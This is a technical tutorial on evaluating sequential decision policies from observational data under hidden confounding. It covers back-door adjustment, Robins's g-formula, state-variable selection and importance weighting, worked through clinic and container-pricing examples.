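# Evaluating sequential decision policies from observational data: back-door adjustment, front-door adjustment and instrumental variables

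## The value of an untried policy and the problem of hidden causes

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one rule for making decisions would perform, using records of decisions that followed a different rule. These records can be a hospital's treatment histories, a retailer's past prices and sales, or a car maker's driving logs. Such estimates are useful because testing a new rule in practice may be slow or dangerous. The subject has roots in biostatistics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions in sequence, and the two fields still use different terms for many of the same concepts.

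A confounder is a variable that affects both an action and the reward or state that follows it. When the records omit a confounder, the usual estimates converge to the wrong value, however many records there are. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give the example of a driver who brakes because of road or weather conditions that the log does not contain. The same conditions make an accident more likely, so accidents in the log cluster around hard braking, and someone who has only the log may conclude that braking causes them. Much of the research on this problem looks for another recorded variable, or a deliberate intervention, that makes it possible to compute the right value.

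### Policies and their value

At each step t of a sequential decision problem, the decision-maker observes a state S_t (a patient's test results, say), takes an action A_t (a treatment or none) and receives a reward R_t, a number measuring how well things went. Then the state changes. A policy gives the probability of each action given the information available at the time. The behaviour policy, written b, is the rule that produced the records. Often nobody wrote it down, as when it consisted of the habits of several hundred doctors. The target policy, written π, is the rule under evaluation, and its policy value is the expected total reward if decisions followed π. For long processes, analysts usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, suggest reading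 γ as an interest rate or as the probability of surviving another step.

Biostatisticians mostly work with dynamic treatment regimes, which are short sequences of decision rules, one per stage of treatment. Each rule may use the patient's whole history. *A scoping review of studies using observational data to optimise dynamic treatment* writes the two-stage case as O1 → A1 → O2 → A2 → Y. Doctors take measurements O1, choose a treatment A1, take new measurements O2, choose a second treatment A2, and observe an outcome Y. In an example that Bareinboim and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a physician starts an alcohol-dependent patient on behavioural therapy or medication, checks the patient's drinking over the next two months, and then continues the treatment or moves to a more intensive combination. The outcome is the number of days of abstinence over twelve months.

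A policy can do much better when it uses the whole history. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case in which the outcome is good exactly when the second treatment differs from the patient's condition at the first stage, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A rule that uses only the second-stage state succeeds half the time, while one that also uses the first-stage condition always succeeds.

With hundreds of steps a full history becomes unmanageable. Reinforcement learning therefore usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which the current state summarises everything in the past that matters for the future. Stock control is a standard example: today's stock level and today's order determine the odds for tomorrow's stock, and last month's orders add nothing. The value V(s) of starting in state s then satisfies an equation named after Richard Bellman:

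V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) V(s') ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward and P(s' | s, a) is the probability that state s' comes next. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, matches the vocabularies of the two fields: a target policy is a dynamic treatment regime, and the behaviour policy's probability of an action is what statisticians call the propensity. He also warns that matching the terms does not supply the assumptions that connect one rule to the other. The equation's weak point is P(s' | s, a), because when hidden causes are present, "the probability of s' after a" has two meanings, and the equation gives the policy value under only one of them.

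### Causal models, diagrams and do(a)

A structural causal model makes the two meanings precise. It consists of an equation for each variable inside the model and a probability distribution for the background variables outside it. Each equation computes its variable from some of the other variables in the model and some of the background variables. In a clinic, the severity U of an illness might be a background variable. One equation computes the treatment A from U and the doctor's inclination that day, and another computes recovery Y from A, U and luck.

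A causal diagram shows only the outline of such a model. An arrow runs from A to Y if A appears in the equation for Y, and a dashed double-headed arrow joins two variables that share an unrecorded cause. The missing arrows are the strong assumptions because, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out, they rule out an influence, whereas an arrow only allows for one.

Diagrams show which variables can carry an association. Association can travel from A to Y along the causal path A → M → Y, where M is an intermediate variable such as the dose absorbed. It can also travel along A ← U → Y, even if A has no effect on Y. Holding M fixed blocks the first path, and holding U fixed blocks the second. Where two arrows collide at a variable, the path is already blocked, and holding that variable fixed can open it. Suppose a ward admits only people who are severely ill or live alone, and that the two conditions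 are unrelated in the town. The path severe illness → admission ← living alone carries no association in the town, but it does among admitted patients, because any of them who does not live alone must be severely ill. In general, a set of variables Z blocks a path if the path runs through a member of Z where arrows do not collide, or if it contains a collision at a variable that is outside Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z.

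The notation do(a) means setting the action A to a, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. In the equations, this replaces the line for A with A = a. In the diagram, it removes every arrow into A. P(Y | a) is the distribution of outcomes among patients whom doctors gave treatment a, whereas P(Y | do(a)) is the distribution we would see if every patient received it.

Statisticians often express the same idea with potential outcomes. Each patient has an outcome Y(1) that would follow treatment and an outcome Y(0) that would follow no treatment. One patient may recover only if treated, and another either way. The records contain only one of the two values for each patient, because each patient is either treated or not. The consistency assumption links potential outcomes to the data by stating that the observed outcome equals the potential outcome for the action the patient received.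 *Doubly Robust Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* extends the notation to sequences, using the anticoagulant warfarin as its example, where every possible series of doses has its own potential history of clotting measurements. Y(a) has the same distribution as Y under do(a), so the choice between the two notations is largely a matter of convenience.

A change of policy is an intervention of the same kind. It substitutes π for the equation by which doctors used to choose and keeps all the other equations. This assumes that the new policy doesn't change those other equations. If patients who hear of the new rule start describing their symptoms differently, the assumption fails and the calculation no longer applies.

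### A treatment that helps and looks harmful

Consider a clinic that sees each patient once. Severity U is 1 for half of the patients and 0 for the rest, and the records do not contain it. Doctors can see it, however, and they treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The probability of recovery is 0.6 + 0.2A − 0.4U. Treatment therefore adds 0.2 for everybody, and averaging over severity gives a recovery rate of 0.40 if the clinic treats nobody and 0.60 if it treats everybody. In 1,000 patients the expected counts are these:

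| Severity | Untreated | Of whom recover | Treated | Of whom recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (U = 0) | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Severe (U = 1) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| All patients | 500 | 260 (52%) | 500 | 240 (48%) |

The analyst sees only the bottom row, which shows a recovery rate of 0.48 among the treated and 0.52 among the untreated. A treatment that helps every kind of patient therefore appears slightly harmful.

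Potential outcomes show where the error comes from. Four in five of the treated patients are severe cases, and only 28% of the treated group would have recovered without treatment, compared with 52% of the untreated group, a difference of −0.24. Treatment raised the treated group's recovery rate by 0.20, so the records show a difference of −0.04. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in experienced doctors who treat aggressively when they sense a serious underlying condition.

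The mistake carries over to any policy. A rule that treats a patient with probability p has a true value of 0.40 + 0.20p, but the recorded rates imply 0.52 − 0.04p. An analyst choosing p from the records would set it to 0, although the best choice is 1.

Collecting more records only makes the wrong estimate look more certain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in recovery runs from about −0.10 to 0.02 with 1,000 patients and from −0.042 to −0.038 with a million. The true effect of 0.20 lies outside both intervals.

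### The confounded Markov decision process

A confounded Markov decision process repeats this situation at every step. *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders* (2020) credits the model to Zhang and Bareinboim in 2016. Wang, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data*, define it as follows. In state s, the hidden variable u takes a value with probability P(u | s). The behaviour policy chooses action a with probability b(a | s, u). The reward and the next state depend on s, a and u. The target policy π(a | s) depends only on s, because whoever applies it will not observe u. Some authors let u affect the next state but not the reward, which they compute from recorded quantities.

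Most methods of off-policy evaluation assume sequential ignorability, meaning that each action is independent of the potential future states and rewards given the recorded history. Here that assumption fails, and Wang and colleagues show how by writing the two transition probabilities as averages over u. In the present notation, the frequency that an analyst would find in the records is

P(s' | s, a) = Σ_u P(s' | s, a, u) P(u | s) b(a | s, u) / b(a | s)

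where b(a | s) = Σ_u P(u | s) b(a | s, u) is the overall rate of action a in state s. The probability that governs a new policy is

P(s' | s, do(a)) = Σ_u P(s' | s, a, u) P(u | s)

The two lines differ only in the factor b(a | s, u) / b(a | s), which measures how much more often the behaviour policy takes action a when the hidden variable equals u than it does in state s overall. Multiplying by this factor turns P(u | s), the make-up of all patients in state s, into P(u | s, a), the make-up of those who received a. The two lines give the same probability of s' if the behaviour policy does not depend on u, which makes the factor 1, or if u has no influence on the next state. Otherwise the gap equals the covariance, across values of u, between the chance of the action and the chance of s', divided by b(a | s). In the clinic, with recovery in place of s', the covariance for treatment is −0.06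 and the treatment rate is 0.5, so the gap is −0.12, the change from 0.60 to 0.48.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) prove in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* that weighting each record by b(a | s) / b(a | s, u) restores the interventional average exactly. Among treated patients in the clinic, a severe case would count 0.625 times and a mild one 2.5 times, giving a weighted recovery rate of 0.60. But computing the weights requires u, the hidden cause.

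Rawat uses a machine-replacement problem to show how much this matters over many steps. The machine has a hidden grade, good or bad with equal chance, that is drawn afresh each period. Under one grade, the operator keeps the machine with probability 0.25, and a low-mileage machine deteriorates with probability 0.3. Under the other, these probabilities are 0.75 and 0.7. If the operator always kept a low-mileage machine, it would deteriorate with probability 0.5, but the frequency among recorded decisions to keep is 0.6. When put through the Bellman equation, this difference of 0.1 lowers the estimated value of the target policy from 5.34 to 4.74. Rawat's simulations, which comprised twenty runs of 2,000 forty-period trajectories, reproduced the formula's error of −0.60 almost exactly.

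Confounding can also hide a good policy completely. In a stock-control example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a manager's orders depend on operating errors that also affect profit. The recorded profit averages 0.1 a day at every combination of stock level and order, so no ordering rule appears better than another. Yet a rule based on the stock level alone would earn 0.82 a day. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total value is 8.2, compared with 1 for the manager's policy.

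The definition above assumes memoryless confounding, in which the hidden variable u takes a fresh value at each step that depends on the current state and on nothing earlier. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gives an accident in the middle of treatment as an example, and contrasts it with an unrecorded genetic condition that stays the same throughout. A memoryless confounder can still be correlated over time. A patient's frailty persists for years, but Bruns-Smith and Zhou explain that it qualifies if the recorded state contains enough age, function and laboratory data to stand in for it. They doubt that medical records could do the same for socioeconomic status.

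Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that under memoryless confounding, any policy that uses only the recorded state operates in an ordinary Markov decision process with transition probabilities P(s' | s, do(a)). The hidden variable averages out, and the Bellman equation is valid again when it uses these probabilities. This simplification is not available in a general partially observable process, where a hidden state carries over from step to step.

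Whether confounding is memoryless can be partly tested. Bruns-Smith and Zhou show that it is memoryless exactly when the recorded states and actions have the Markov property, provided that every action and transition has positive probability, the behaviour policy responds to the hidden variable, and dependences do not happen to cancel. The test cannot detect the hidden variable itself, only its memory, so records may pass the test and still give the wrong transition probabilities.

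### Identification and estimation

In a hypothetical second clinic, severity affects neither treatment nor recovery. Its doctors toss a fair coin to decide whom to treat, and patients recover with probability 0.48 if treated and 0.52 if not, so treatment lowers the probability of recovery by 0.04. Its records of treatments and outcomes have exactly the same distribution as those of the first clinic, where treatment raises that probability by 0.20. No calculation from treatments and outcomes alone can return 0.20 for one clinic and −0.04 for the other, because its input has the same distribution in both.

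This is a failure of identification. Identifying a causal quantity means showing that, under stated assumptions, it equals a formula in the distribution of the observed data. If two models satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data but give different values for the quantity, no such formula exists. The do-calculus, a set of three rules due to Judea Pearl for rewriting expressions that contain do(a), is one systematic way to find a formula when there is one. As Liao and colleagues describe it, the analyst applies the rules until no do remains. Estimation comes afterwards and concerns how to approximate the formula from finitely many records and how large the error is likely to be. Larger samples, clever regression and machine learning help with estimation but cannot make up for a missing identification argument, which is why Rawat insists on keeping the two questions separate.

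The two clinics illustrate a general problem. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for every environment with the diagram of a confounded Markov decision process, there is a second environment with the same diagram that yields the same recorded transitions and rewards but different ones under intervention. For H steps with each reward between 0 and 1, Kausik and colleagues construct pairs of environments whose records are identical but whose values under the same target policy differ by 2εH, where ε can be as large as 1/2 − 1/H². For ten steps, that is a gap of 9.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, even though the hidden variable in their construction is memoryless. Limiting how strongly the behaviour policy may respond to the hidden variable makes it possible to bound the value, but this narrows the gap without eliminating it.

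Identification depends on assumptions, and a false assumption gives the wrong answer with no visible sign of error. If we assume that treatment was as good as random, we identify its effect as −0.04 in both clinics. That is correct for the second clinic and badly wrong for the first, and neither clinic's records would reveal the error. Telling the clinics apart requires information beyond the two columns, such as a severity score from the chart or data from a month in which the first clinic assigned treatment by coin toss.

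## Adjusting for recorded causes at every step

Suppose the first clinic starts recording a severity score in every chart. The analyst can now compare patients of equal severity and then average the recovery rates of mild and severe patients, who are equally common. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 for treating everybody and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 for treating nobody. Both figures are correct because the earlier records lacked only the severity score.

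### One decision

The back-door criterion, which Judea Pearl proposed in 1993, gives conditions under which this kind of averaging works. A back-door path from A to Y is a path that begins with an arrow into A, such as A ← U → Y. A set of recorded variables Z meets the criterion if it contains no descendant of A and blocks every back-door path from A to Y. In that case

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z)

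The proof starts from the law of total probability, by which P(y | do(a)) is the sum over z of P(y | do(a), z) P(z | do(a)). Z is not a descendant of A, so setting A does not change its distribution, and P(z | do(a)) = P(z). Once Z blocks every back-door path, the only association left between A and Y is the causal one, so P(y | do(a), z) = P(y | a, z). The misleading rate of 0.48 among treated patients came from averaging over P(z | a) instead of P(z).

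A policy whose actions depend on Z has the value Σ_z P(z) Σ_a π(a | z) E[Y | a, z]. For example, if the clinic treated only severe patients, half of all patients would recover (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50).

The same adjustment corrects the Bellman equation when a confounder is memoryless and recorded in the log. Rawat's procedure is to estimate P(s' | s, a, z) and P(z | s) from the log, average the first over the second to obtain P(s' | s, do(a)), and solve the equation with these transition probabilities. In his machine-replacement problem, an operator who recorded the machine's grade could remove the error this way.

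### Three assumptions for a sequence

The clinic now sees each patient twice. At each visit, the doctors treat 80% of the patients who are severely ill that day and 20% of the others. These treatment decisions are A1 and A2. Severity at the first visit, S1, is 1 for half of the patients. Severity at the second visit, S2, is 1 with probability 0.3 + 0.4S1 − 0.2A1, so treatment at the first visit makes severe illness at the second less likely. After the second decision, the patient recovers with probability 0.6 + 0.2A2 − 0.4S2.

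This is harder than two separate decisions because the first treatment affects S2, and S2 affects the choice of the second treatment. James Robins, a biostatistician, solved the general problem in 1986. His solution needs three assumptions, which are easiest to write with potential outcomes. Let S2(a1) be the severity a patient would have at the second visit after first action a1, and let Y(a1, a2) be the outcome after both actions.

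Consistency now has to hold at both visits. If A1 = a1, then S2 = S2(a1). If A1 = a1 and A2 = a2, then Y = Y(a1, a2).

Sequential ignorability, the assumption that fails in a confounded Markov decision process, comes to two statements here, with ⊥ for "is independent of":

A1 ⊥ {S2(a1), Y(a1, a2)} given S1

A2 ⊥ Y(a1, a2) given S1, A1 = a1 and S2

A trial that randomises each treatment, with probabilities that depend only on the record, satisfies both conditions by design. In ordinary practice, they hold if the record contains everything that guides the doctors and also bears on the patient's future. Bareinboim and colleagues say it is hard to know whether the conditions hold unless they follow from randomisation or from an explicit model of the environment.

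Positivity means that if the target policy might take an action after some history, the behaviour policy had a non-zero chance of taking it after the same history. This only needs to hold for histories that can arise under the target policy.

The value of a policy π can now be written out. All sums below run over s1, a1, s2 and a2.

V(π) = Σ P(s1) π(a1 | s1) P(S2(a1) = s2 | s1) π(a2 | s1, a1, s2) E[Y(a1, a2) | s1, S2(a1) = s2]

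This line only describes what following π means. A patient arrives with severity s1, the policy picks a1, the severity that a1 leads to appears, the policy picks a2, and the outcome follows. Two of the factors contain potential outcomes, and the assumptions turn each of them into something the records contain. For the second visit's severity:

P(S2(a1) = s2 | s1)

= P(S2(a1) = s2 | s1, A1 = a1) (sequential ignorability of A1; positivity ensures that such patients exist)

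= P(s2 | s1, a1) (consistency)

For the outcome:

E[Y(a1, a2) | s1, S2(a1) = s2]

= E[Y(a1, a2) | s1, A1 = a1, S2(a1) = s2] (sequential ignorability of A1, with positivity)

= E[Y(a1, a2) | s1, a1, s2] (consistency, applied to S2)

= E[Y(a1, a2) | s1, a1, s2, A2 = a2] (sequential ignorability of A2, with positivity)

= E[Y | s1, a1, s2, a2] (consistency, applied to Y)

Substituting both results gives Robins's g-formula:

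V(π) = Σ P(s1) π(a1 | s1) P(s2 | s1, a1) π(a2 | s1, a1, s2) E[Y | s1, a1, s2, a2]

Each further decision adds one factor for the new state and one for the policy. The behaviour policy's own probabilities do not appear, so nobody has to know or model how the doctors decided. (An equivalent version reweights the recorded outcomes and does use those probabilities.)

In practice, one computes the formula backwards from the last step. Dawid and Didelez (2010), in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies*, start with the expected outcome after each complete history, average it over the policy's last action, then over the last state, and so on back to the beginning. They recognise this as backward induction, as in dynamic programming. The Bellman equation is the same recursion when the current state can replace the whole history.

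Whether positivity holds depends on the policy being evaluated. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, an analyst could still evaluate a rule that treats all severe patients, but not a rule that treats no one, because there would be no records of how often untreated severe patients recover. Long sequences cause a similar problem in practice, even when positivity holds. A patient who is severe at ten visits in a row has a chance of 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, of going untreated at all of them, so no realistic database would contain such a patient.

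### The two visits in numbers

For each pair of severities, the table gives the share of patients who would have that pair under a policy and the rate at which they would recover. Each share is P(s1) P(s2 | s1, a1).

| First visit | Second visit | Share if always treated | Recover | Share if never treated | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Mild | 0.45 | 80% | 0.35 | 60% |
| Mild | Severe | 0.05 | 40% | 0.15 | 20% |
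| Severe | Mild | 0.25 | 80% | 0.15 | 60% |
| Severe | Severe | 0.25 | 40% | 0.35 | 20% |

Multiplying and adding gives 0.68 for always treating and 0.40 for never treating, which are the true values. Raw averages rank the two policies in the wrong order. Of the patients treated twice, 50.3% recover, against 54.7% of those never treated. The reason is the same as in the one-visit clinic. Among patients treated twice, 74% were severe at the second visit, but only 30% would be if the clinic treated everybody. Among those never treated, 13% were severe, but 50% would be if the clinic treated nobody.

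The formula also works for rules that depend on the patient's condition. Treating exactly those patients who are severe on the day has a value of 0.52, slightly worse than the doctors' mixed habits (0.528) and far worse than treating everyone.

### Why a single regression fails

Regressing recovery on S1, A1, S2 and A2 and adding the coefficients of the two treatments understates the advantage of always treating. With unlimited data, the coefficient of A2 is 0.20 and the coefficient of A1 is zero, so the sum is 0.20, but the true advantage is 0.28. The missing 0.08 is the entire effect of the first treatment, which lowers the chance of a severe second visit by 0.2, and a severe second visit lowers recovery by 0.4. The regression misses this effect because it compares patients with the same S2, and the first treatment affects recovery through S2.

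Leaving S2 out is worse, because S2 confounds the second treatment. If the analyst compares recovery rates within each value of S1 and then averages over S1, the rate is 0.58 for patients treated twice and 0.51 for patients never treated, a difference of only 0.07. The analyst therefore has to adjust for S2 when assessing A2, but must not hold S2 fixed when assessing A1. The g-formula does both by averaging over S2 with weights P(s2 | s1, a1), which depend on the first treatment.

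A regression can also show an effect that does not exist. Suppose the clinic assigns the first treatment, A1, by coin toss, and the treatment relieves a symptom L but does not affect recovery Y. Half of the patients have an unrecorded frailty U, which makes the symptom more likely and recovery less likely. The symptom occurs with probability 0.3 + 0.4U − 0.2A1 and recovery with probability 0.8 − 0.4U. Treated and untreated patients then recover at the same rate, 0.60. But among patients with the symptom, 47% of the treated and 52% of the untreated recover, and among patients without it, 66% and 68% do. The treatment looks harmful in both groups because L is a collider on the path A1 → L ← U → Y. Patients who have the symptom despite treatment are more likely to be frail than untreated patients who have it. The g-formula weights the same group rates by the probability of having or not having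 the symptom under each treatment, which gives 0.3 × 0.467 + 0.7 × 0.657 = 0.60 for the treated and 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.60 for the untreated.

*Estimation of Effects of Sequential Treatments by Reparameterizing Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Robins and Wasserman, 2013), a conference paper from 1997, analyses a trial with this structure. Patients with AIDS receive a random dose of the drug AZT. Doctors later check for anaemia, which AZT can cause, and then give a second random dose, with probabilities that depend on the first dose and the result of the check. The outcome is the amount of virus in the blood, and unrecorded immune function affects both anaemia and that outcome. If AZT has no effect on the virus, an analyst who tests for an effect with a regression that includes anaemia will still almost certainly report one in large samples.

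Robins and Wasserman also show that estimating the g-formula with simple models can make a treatment with no effect appear to have one. Analysts often use a linear regression for the virus and a logistic regression for anaemia. The formula then gives a straight line in the first dose plus a multiple of the S-shaped anaemia curve. That sum can be the same for every dose only if anaemia is unrelated to the virus or AZT does not change the risk of anaemia, and neither is true in this trial. The two models therefore cannot both be right when AZT has no effect on the virus, and in large samples the analyst rejects a true hypothesis of no effect nearly every time. The error comes entirely from the estimation, since the g-formula is still correct in this trial. Robins and Wasserman add that a few interaction terms do not solve the problem, and they recommend models that describe the treatment effect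 directly.

### Hidden causes that do no harm

The g-formula gave the right answer in the last clinic example, even though frailty was hidden, because frailty did not influence the treatment. Sequential ignorability rules out only some hidden causes, and several authors have tried to specify exactly which ones.

Instead of potential outcomes, Dawid and Didelez use an indicator for the regime in force, which is either the observational one that produced the records or the intervention under study. Their stability condition requires each new measurement to have the same distribution in both regimes, given the recorded history and actions. The g-formula then follows almost immediately, because every factor the analyst needs under the intervention equals a factor in the observational data, though positivity is still necessary. Stability may fail for reasons other than hidden causes. In their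 example, a school assigns extra home tutoring to certain pupils. The assignment brings procedures and expectations that would be absent if the pupil had asked for the tutoring, so the same hours of tutoring may have different results.

Two arguments can support stability when hidden variables exist. Under sequential randomisation, the hidden variables do not influence the actions once the record is taken into account. Under sequential irrelevance, doctors may act on hidden information, but that information does not help predict later measurements or the outcome, given the record. For example, a doctor could prescribe partly by the patient's accent without harming the analysis if, given the record, accent does not help predict the course of the illness. The second argument also needs positivity to hold for the hidden variables. To check stability on a diagram, one applies the back-door criterion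 to each new measurement and all the actions before it. Records from a single regime can never establish stability, because stability concerns how two regimes compare.

Some questions can be answered under a weaker condition than stability. *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables* (Pearl and Robins, 2013; first published in 1995) considers patients with AIDS who receive bactrim at two times, in doses A1 and A2. The drug prevents PCP, a form of pneumonia, and may also prevent death in other ways. Doctors based the first dose on the patient's earlier PCP history U1, which the data omit. They based the second on the first dose and on new episodes of PCP, recorded as Z. In the model, PCP does not itself cause death, because doctors can treat it effectively, but it reflects an unrecorded immune status U2 that affects survival Y. U1 influences both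 A1 and Z, so stability fails at the first step, but the effect of a fixed pair of doses on survival is still identifiable.

Their criterion applies to each action in turn. For each action A_k, the analyst looks for a set Z_k of recorded variables that neither A_k nor any later action affects. The analyst then deletes all arrows out of A_k from the diagram, which leaves only the back-door paths from A_k. The analyst also deletes all arrows into later actions, because the plan will set those actions. Z_1 to Z_k and the earlier actions must block every path between A_k and Y in the remaining diagram.

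For the first dose of bactrim, the remaining path is A1 ← U1 → Z ← U2 → Y. It is already blocked at the collider Z, so Z_1 can be empty. For the second dose, Z blocks A2 ← Z ← U2 → Y, and the first dose blocks the path that runs back through A1 and U1. The two checks justify the following steps:

P(y | do(a1), do(a2))

= P(y | a1, do(a2)) (check for the first dose)

= Σ_z P(y | a1, z, do(a2)) P(z | a1, do(a2)) (total probability)

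= Σ_z P(y | a1, z, do(a2)) P(z | a1) (the second dose comes after Z and cannot affect it)

= Σ_z P(y | a1, z, a2) P(z | a1) (check for the second dose)

This looks like the ordinary g-formula, but P(z | a1) is not the rate of PCP that dose a1 would produce, because the hidden history U1 distorts it. The final sum is still right for survival. A method of this kind can therefore fail if the loss depends on intermediate variables as well as the final outcome, as Dawid and Didelez point out in their general treatment. Someone who wanted to count episodes of PCP along with deaths could not rely on it.

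The second restriction, which matters more for policy evaluation, is that the new plan must ignore Z, because the argument deleted the arrow from Z to A2. If a policy adjusts the second dose to new episodes of PCP, the arrow stays, and A1 ← U1 → Z → A2 → Y is an open back-door path. Dawid and Didelez find that the data identify only strategies in which the second dose depends on nothing but the first. Bareinboim and colleagues build this restriction into a sequential back-door condition for policies. They replace the arrows into later actions with arrows from the variables that the policy uses, whereas Pearl and Robins delete them. This makes the condition stricter, but when it holds, the g-formula gives the value of every policy in the class. It can hold even when hidden variables influence both an action and the state recorded just before it, as long as the recorded variables block the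 hidden variables' paths to the reward.

A set Z_k that passes at one step can make every choice fail at the next. Pearl and Robins prove that a safe default is to include in each Z_k all recorded variables that the current and later actions do not affect and that are ancestors of A_k or of Y in the reduced diagram. If this choice fails, so does every other. The proof uses the fact that once some set blocks all paths between two variables, adding ancestors of either variable cannot reopen a path, although adding other variables can.

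### Choosing the state

An analyst can condition on a patient's whole history when there are only two hospital visits, but not on the whole history of a company that resets its prices every week for ten years. In the second case, the analyst has to choose which recorded variables make up the state. This choice doesn't come up in textbook problems such as chess, where the board is the state. *A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning* (Andersen and Zhao, 2025) gives three conditions on a diagram under which a chosen state is good enough.

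The nested-states condition allows a variable into the state only if it is new, was in the previous state, or is the previous action, so a dropped variable cannot return. Memorylessness requires the current state to separate earlier states and actions from the next new state variables and rewards. The dynamic back-door condition requires the state at the time of each action to block every back-door path from that action to new state variables and rewards at all later times. With consistency and positivity, these conditions yield a g-formula whose factors depend only on the current state and action. In the two-visit clinic, a state containing only current severity satisfies all three conditions. If recovery also depended directly on first-visit severity, S1, memorylessness would fail unless S1 stayed in the state at the second visit.

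The back-door condition has to cover all later times because checking only the next measurement can miss confounding. Suppose the clinic's doctors ignored S1 and based the first treatment only on an unrecorded genetic risk that affects recovery after the second visit but not S1 or S2. If the second state consists of A1 and S2, memorylessness holds, and the state at each visit blocks every back-door path from the treatment to the next measurement. But the first treatment is still confounded with the final outcome, and no choice of state can remove that confounding. Andersen and Zhao prove that checking only the next measurement is enough when states never include the previous action. Many games meet this requirement, but pricing problems usually don't.

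Their main example comes from container shipping (Andersen works at Maersk). Each week a company sets a price for a container slot on the next vessel and then receives bookings. Its staff consider last week's price and bookings when they set the new price. In this simple version, last week's price is a sufficient state. Three small changes to the example have very different consequences.

In one case, staff hear rumours about competitors' prices, which also affect bookings. The company has no record of these rumours, so no possible state satisfies the dynamic back-door condition. In another case, customers compare this week's price with last week's, so a model with an empty state violates memorylessness. Adding last week's price to the state fixes this.

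The remaining change concerns the capacity on the route, which the company knows when it sets the price. Capacity depends on the strength of the market and on congestion in the ports, neither of which is recorded. A strong market leads the company to add capacity and also brings more bookings, while congestion reduces the supply of containers and pushes the price up. Capacity is therefore a collider between congestion and the market, although it resembles an ideal control variable because it is recorded in advance and correlated with both price and bookings. Among weeks with equal capacity, those with congested ports tend to have a strong market, since otherwise capacity would have been lower. High prices then coincide with high demand, and customers seem less sensitive to price than they are. A state with last week's price and no capacity satisfies all the conditions, but adding capacity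 breaks identification. Conditioning on the entire recorded history therefore isn't always safe, even though it guarantees nested states and memorylessness.

Diagrams that draw the whole state as one node can also suggest confounding where the original variables satisfy the back-door condition. If each state includes the previous action, anything hidden that influences an action also influences the next state in the diagram, so it looks like a confounder of the two. Andersen and Zhao advise against such diagrams. In partially observed processes, where a hidden state persists, anything short of the full history is generally not memoryless.

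They also tested how a poor choice of state affects revenue. In a more detailed simulator, the company sets a price two weeks before each fixed-capacity vessel departs and revises it a week later. A standard algorithm, policy iteration, learned prices from 100,000 simulated histories of 500 weeks each. The basic state held the latest initial price, the bookings at that price and two estimates of demand. The table shows the change in revenue relative to the pricing policy that produced the data. Where a cell has several results, they are ordered from the weakest simulated disturbance to the strongest.

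| Scenario | Condition that the basic state violates | Basic state | Corrected state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | +4.4% | Not needed |
| Demand persists from week to week | Memorylessness | +4.4%, +4.3%, +0.05% | Only the full history would do |
| Customers respond to price cuts | Dynamic back-door | −9%, −15%, −15% | +10%, +26%, +62% |
| Staff hear competitors' prices | Dynamic back-door | +9.7%, −2.3%, −3.4% | None exists |

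These figures come from a simulator designed for the study, and they measure how well the learned prices performed, which only indirectly indicates how wrong the estimated values were. They suggest that violating a condition removes the guarantee but does not make failure certain. The learned prices still gained nearly 10% when rumours about competitors were weak, and persistence in demand had little effect until it was very strong. The largest losses occurred where customers responded to price cuts. In that case the state omitted the previous revised price, which the company had on record.

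## Estimators for fully recorded causes, and policies that see less than the records

Once the g-formula identifies the value of a policy, the analyst still has to estimate it from finitely many records. One method models how the doctors chose treatments, another models how patients fared afterwards, and a third combines the two models. All three rely on sequential ignorability and positivity.

### Weighting and regression

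Importance weighting reuses the recorded outcomes but counts some patients more than others. Let h_t be the recorded history up to and including the state at step t. After t steps, a record has the weight

ρ_1:t = Π_{k≤t} π(a_k | h_k) / b(a_k | h_k)

and the estimated policy value is the average over all records of Σ_t γ^(t−1) ρ_1:t R_t. This works because the probability of a history contains one factor for each action and one for each new state or reward. Changing the policy changes only the action factors, and the weight swaps b for π in each of them. An older version multiplies every reward by the weight of the complete sequence. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the step-by-step version, since later actions cannot affect an earlier reward and their factors only add noise.

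For the policy of always treating in the two-visit clinic, anyone who missed a treatment has weight zero. The remaining patients look like this:

| First visit | Second visit | Treated twice, per 1,000 patients | Weight | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Mild | 18 | 25 | 80% |
| Mild | Severe | 8 | 6.25 | 40% |
| Severe | Mild | 40 | 6.25 | 80% |
| Severe | Severe | 160 | 1.56 | 40% |

The weighted recoveries add up to 680 per 1,000, which matches the true value of 0.68. But 360 of the 680 come from the 18 patients who were mild at both visits, and one extra recovery among them raises the estimate by 0.025. A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This adds a small bias that vanishes as records accumulate, and it usually makes the estimate much less variable.

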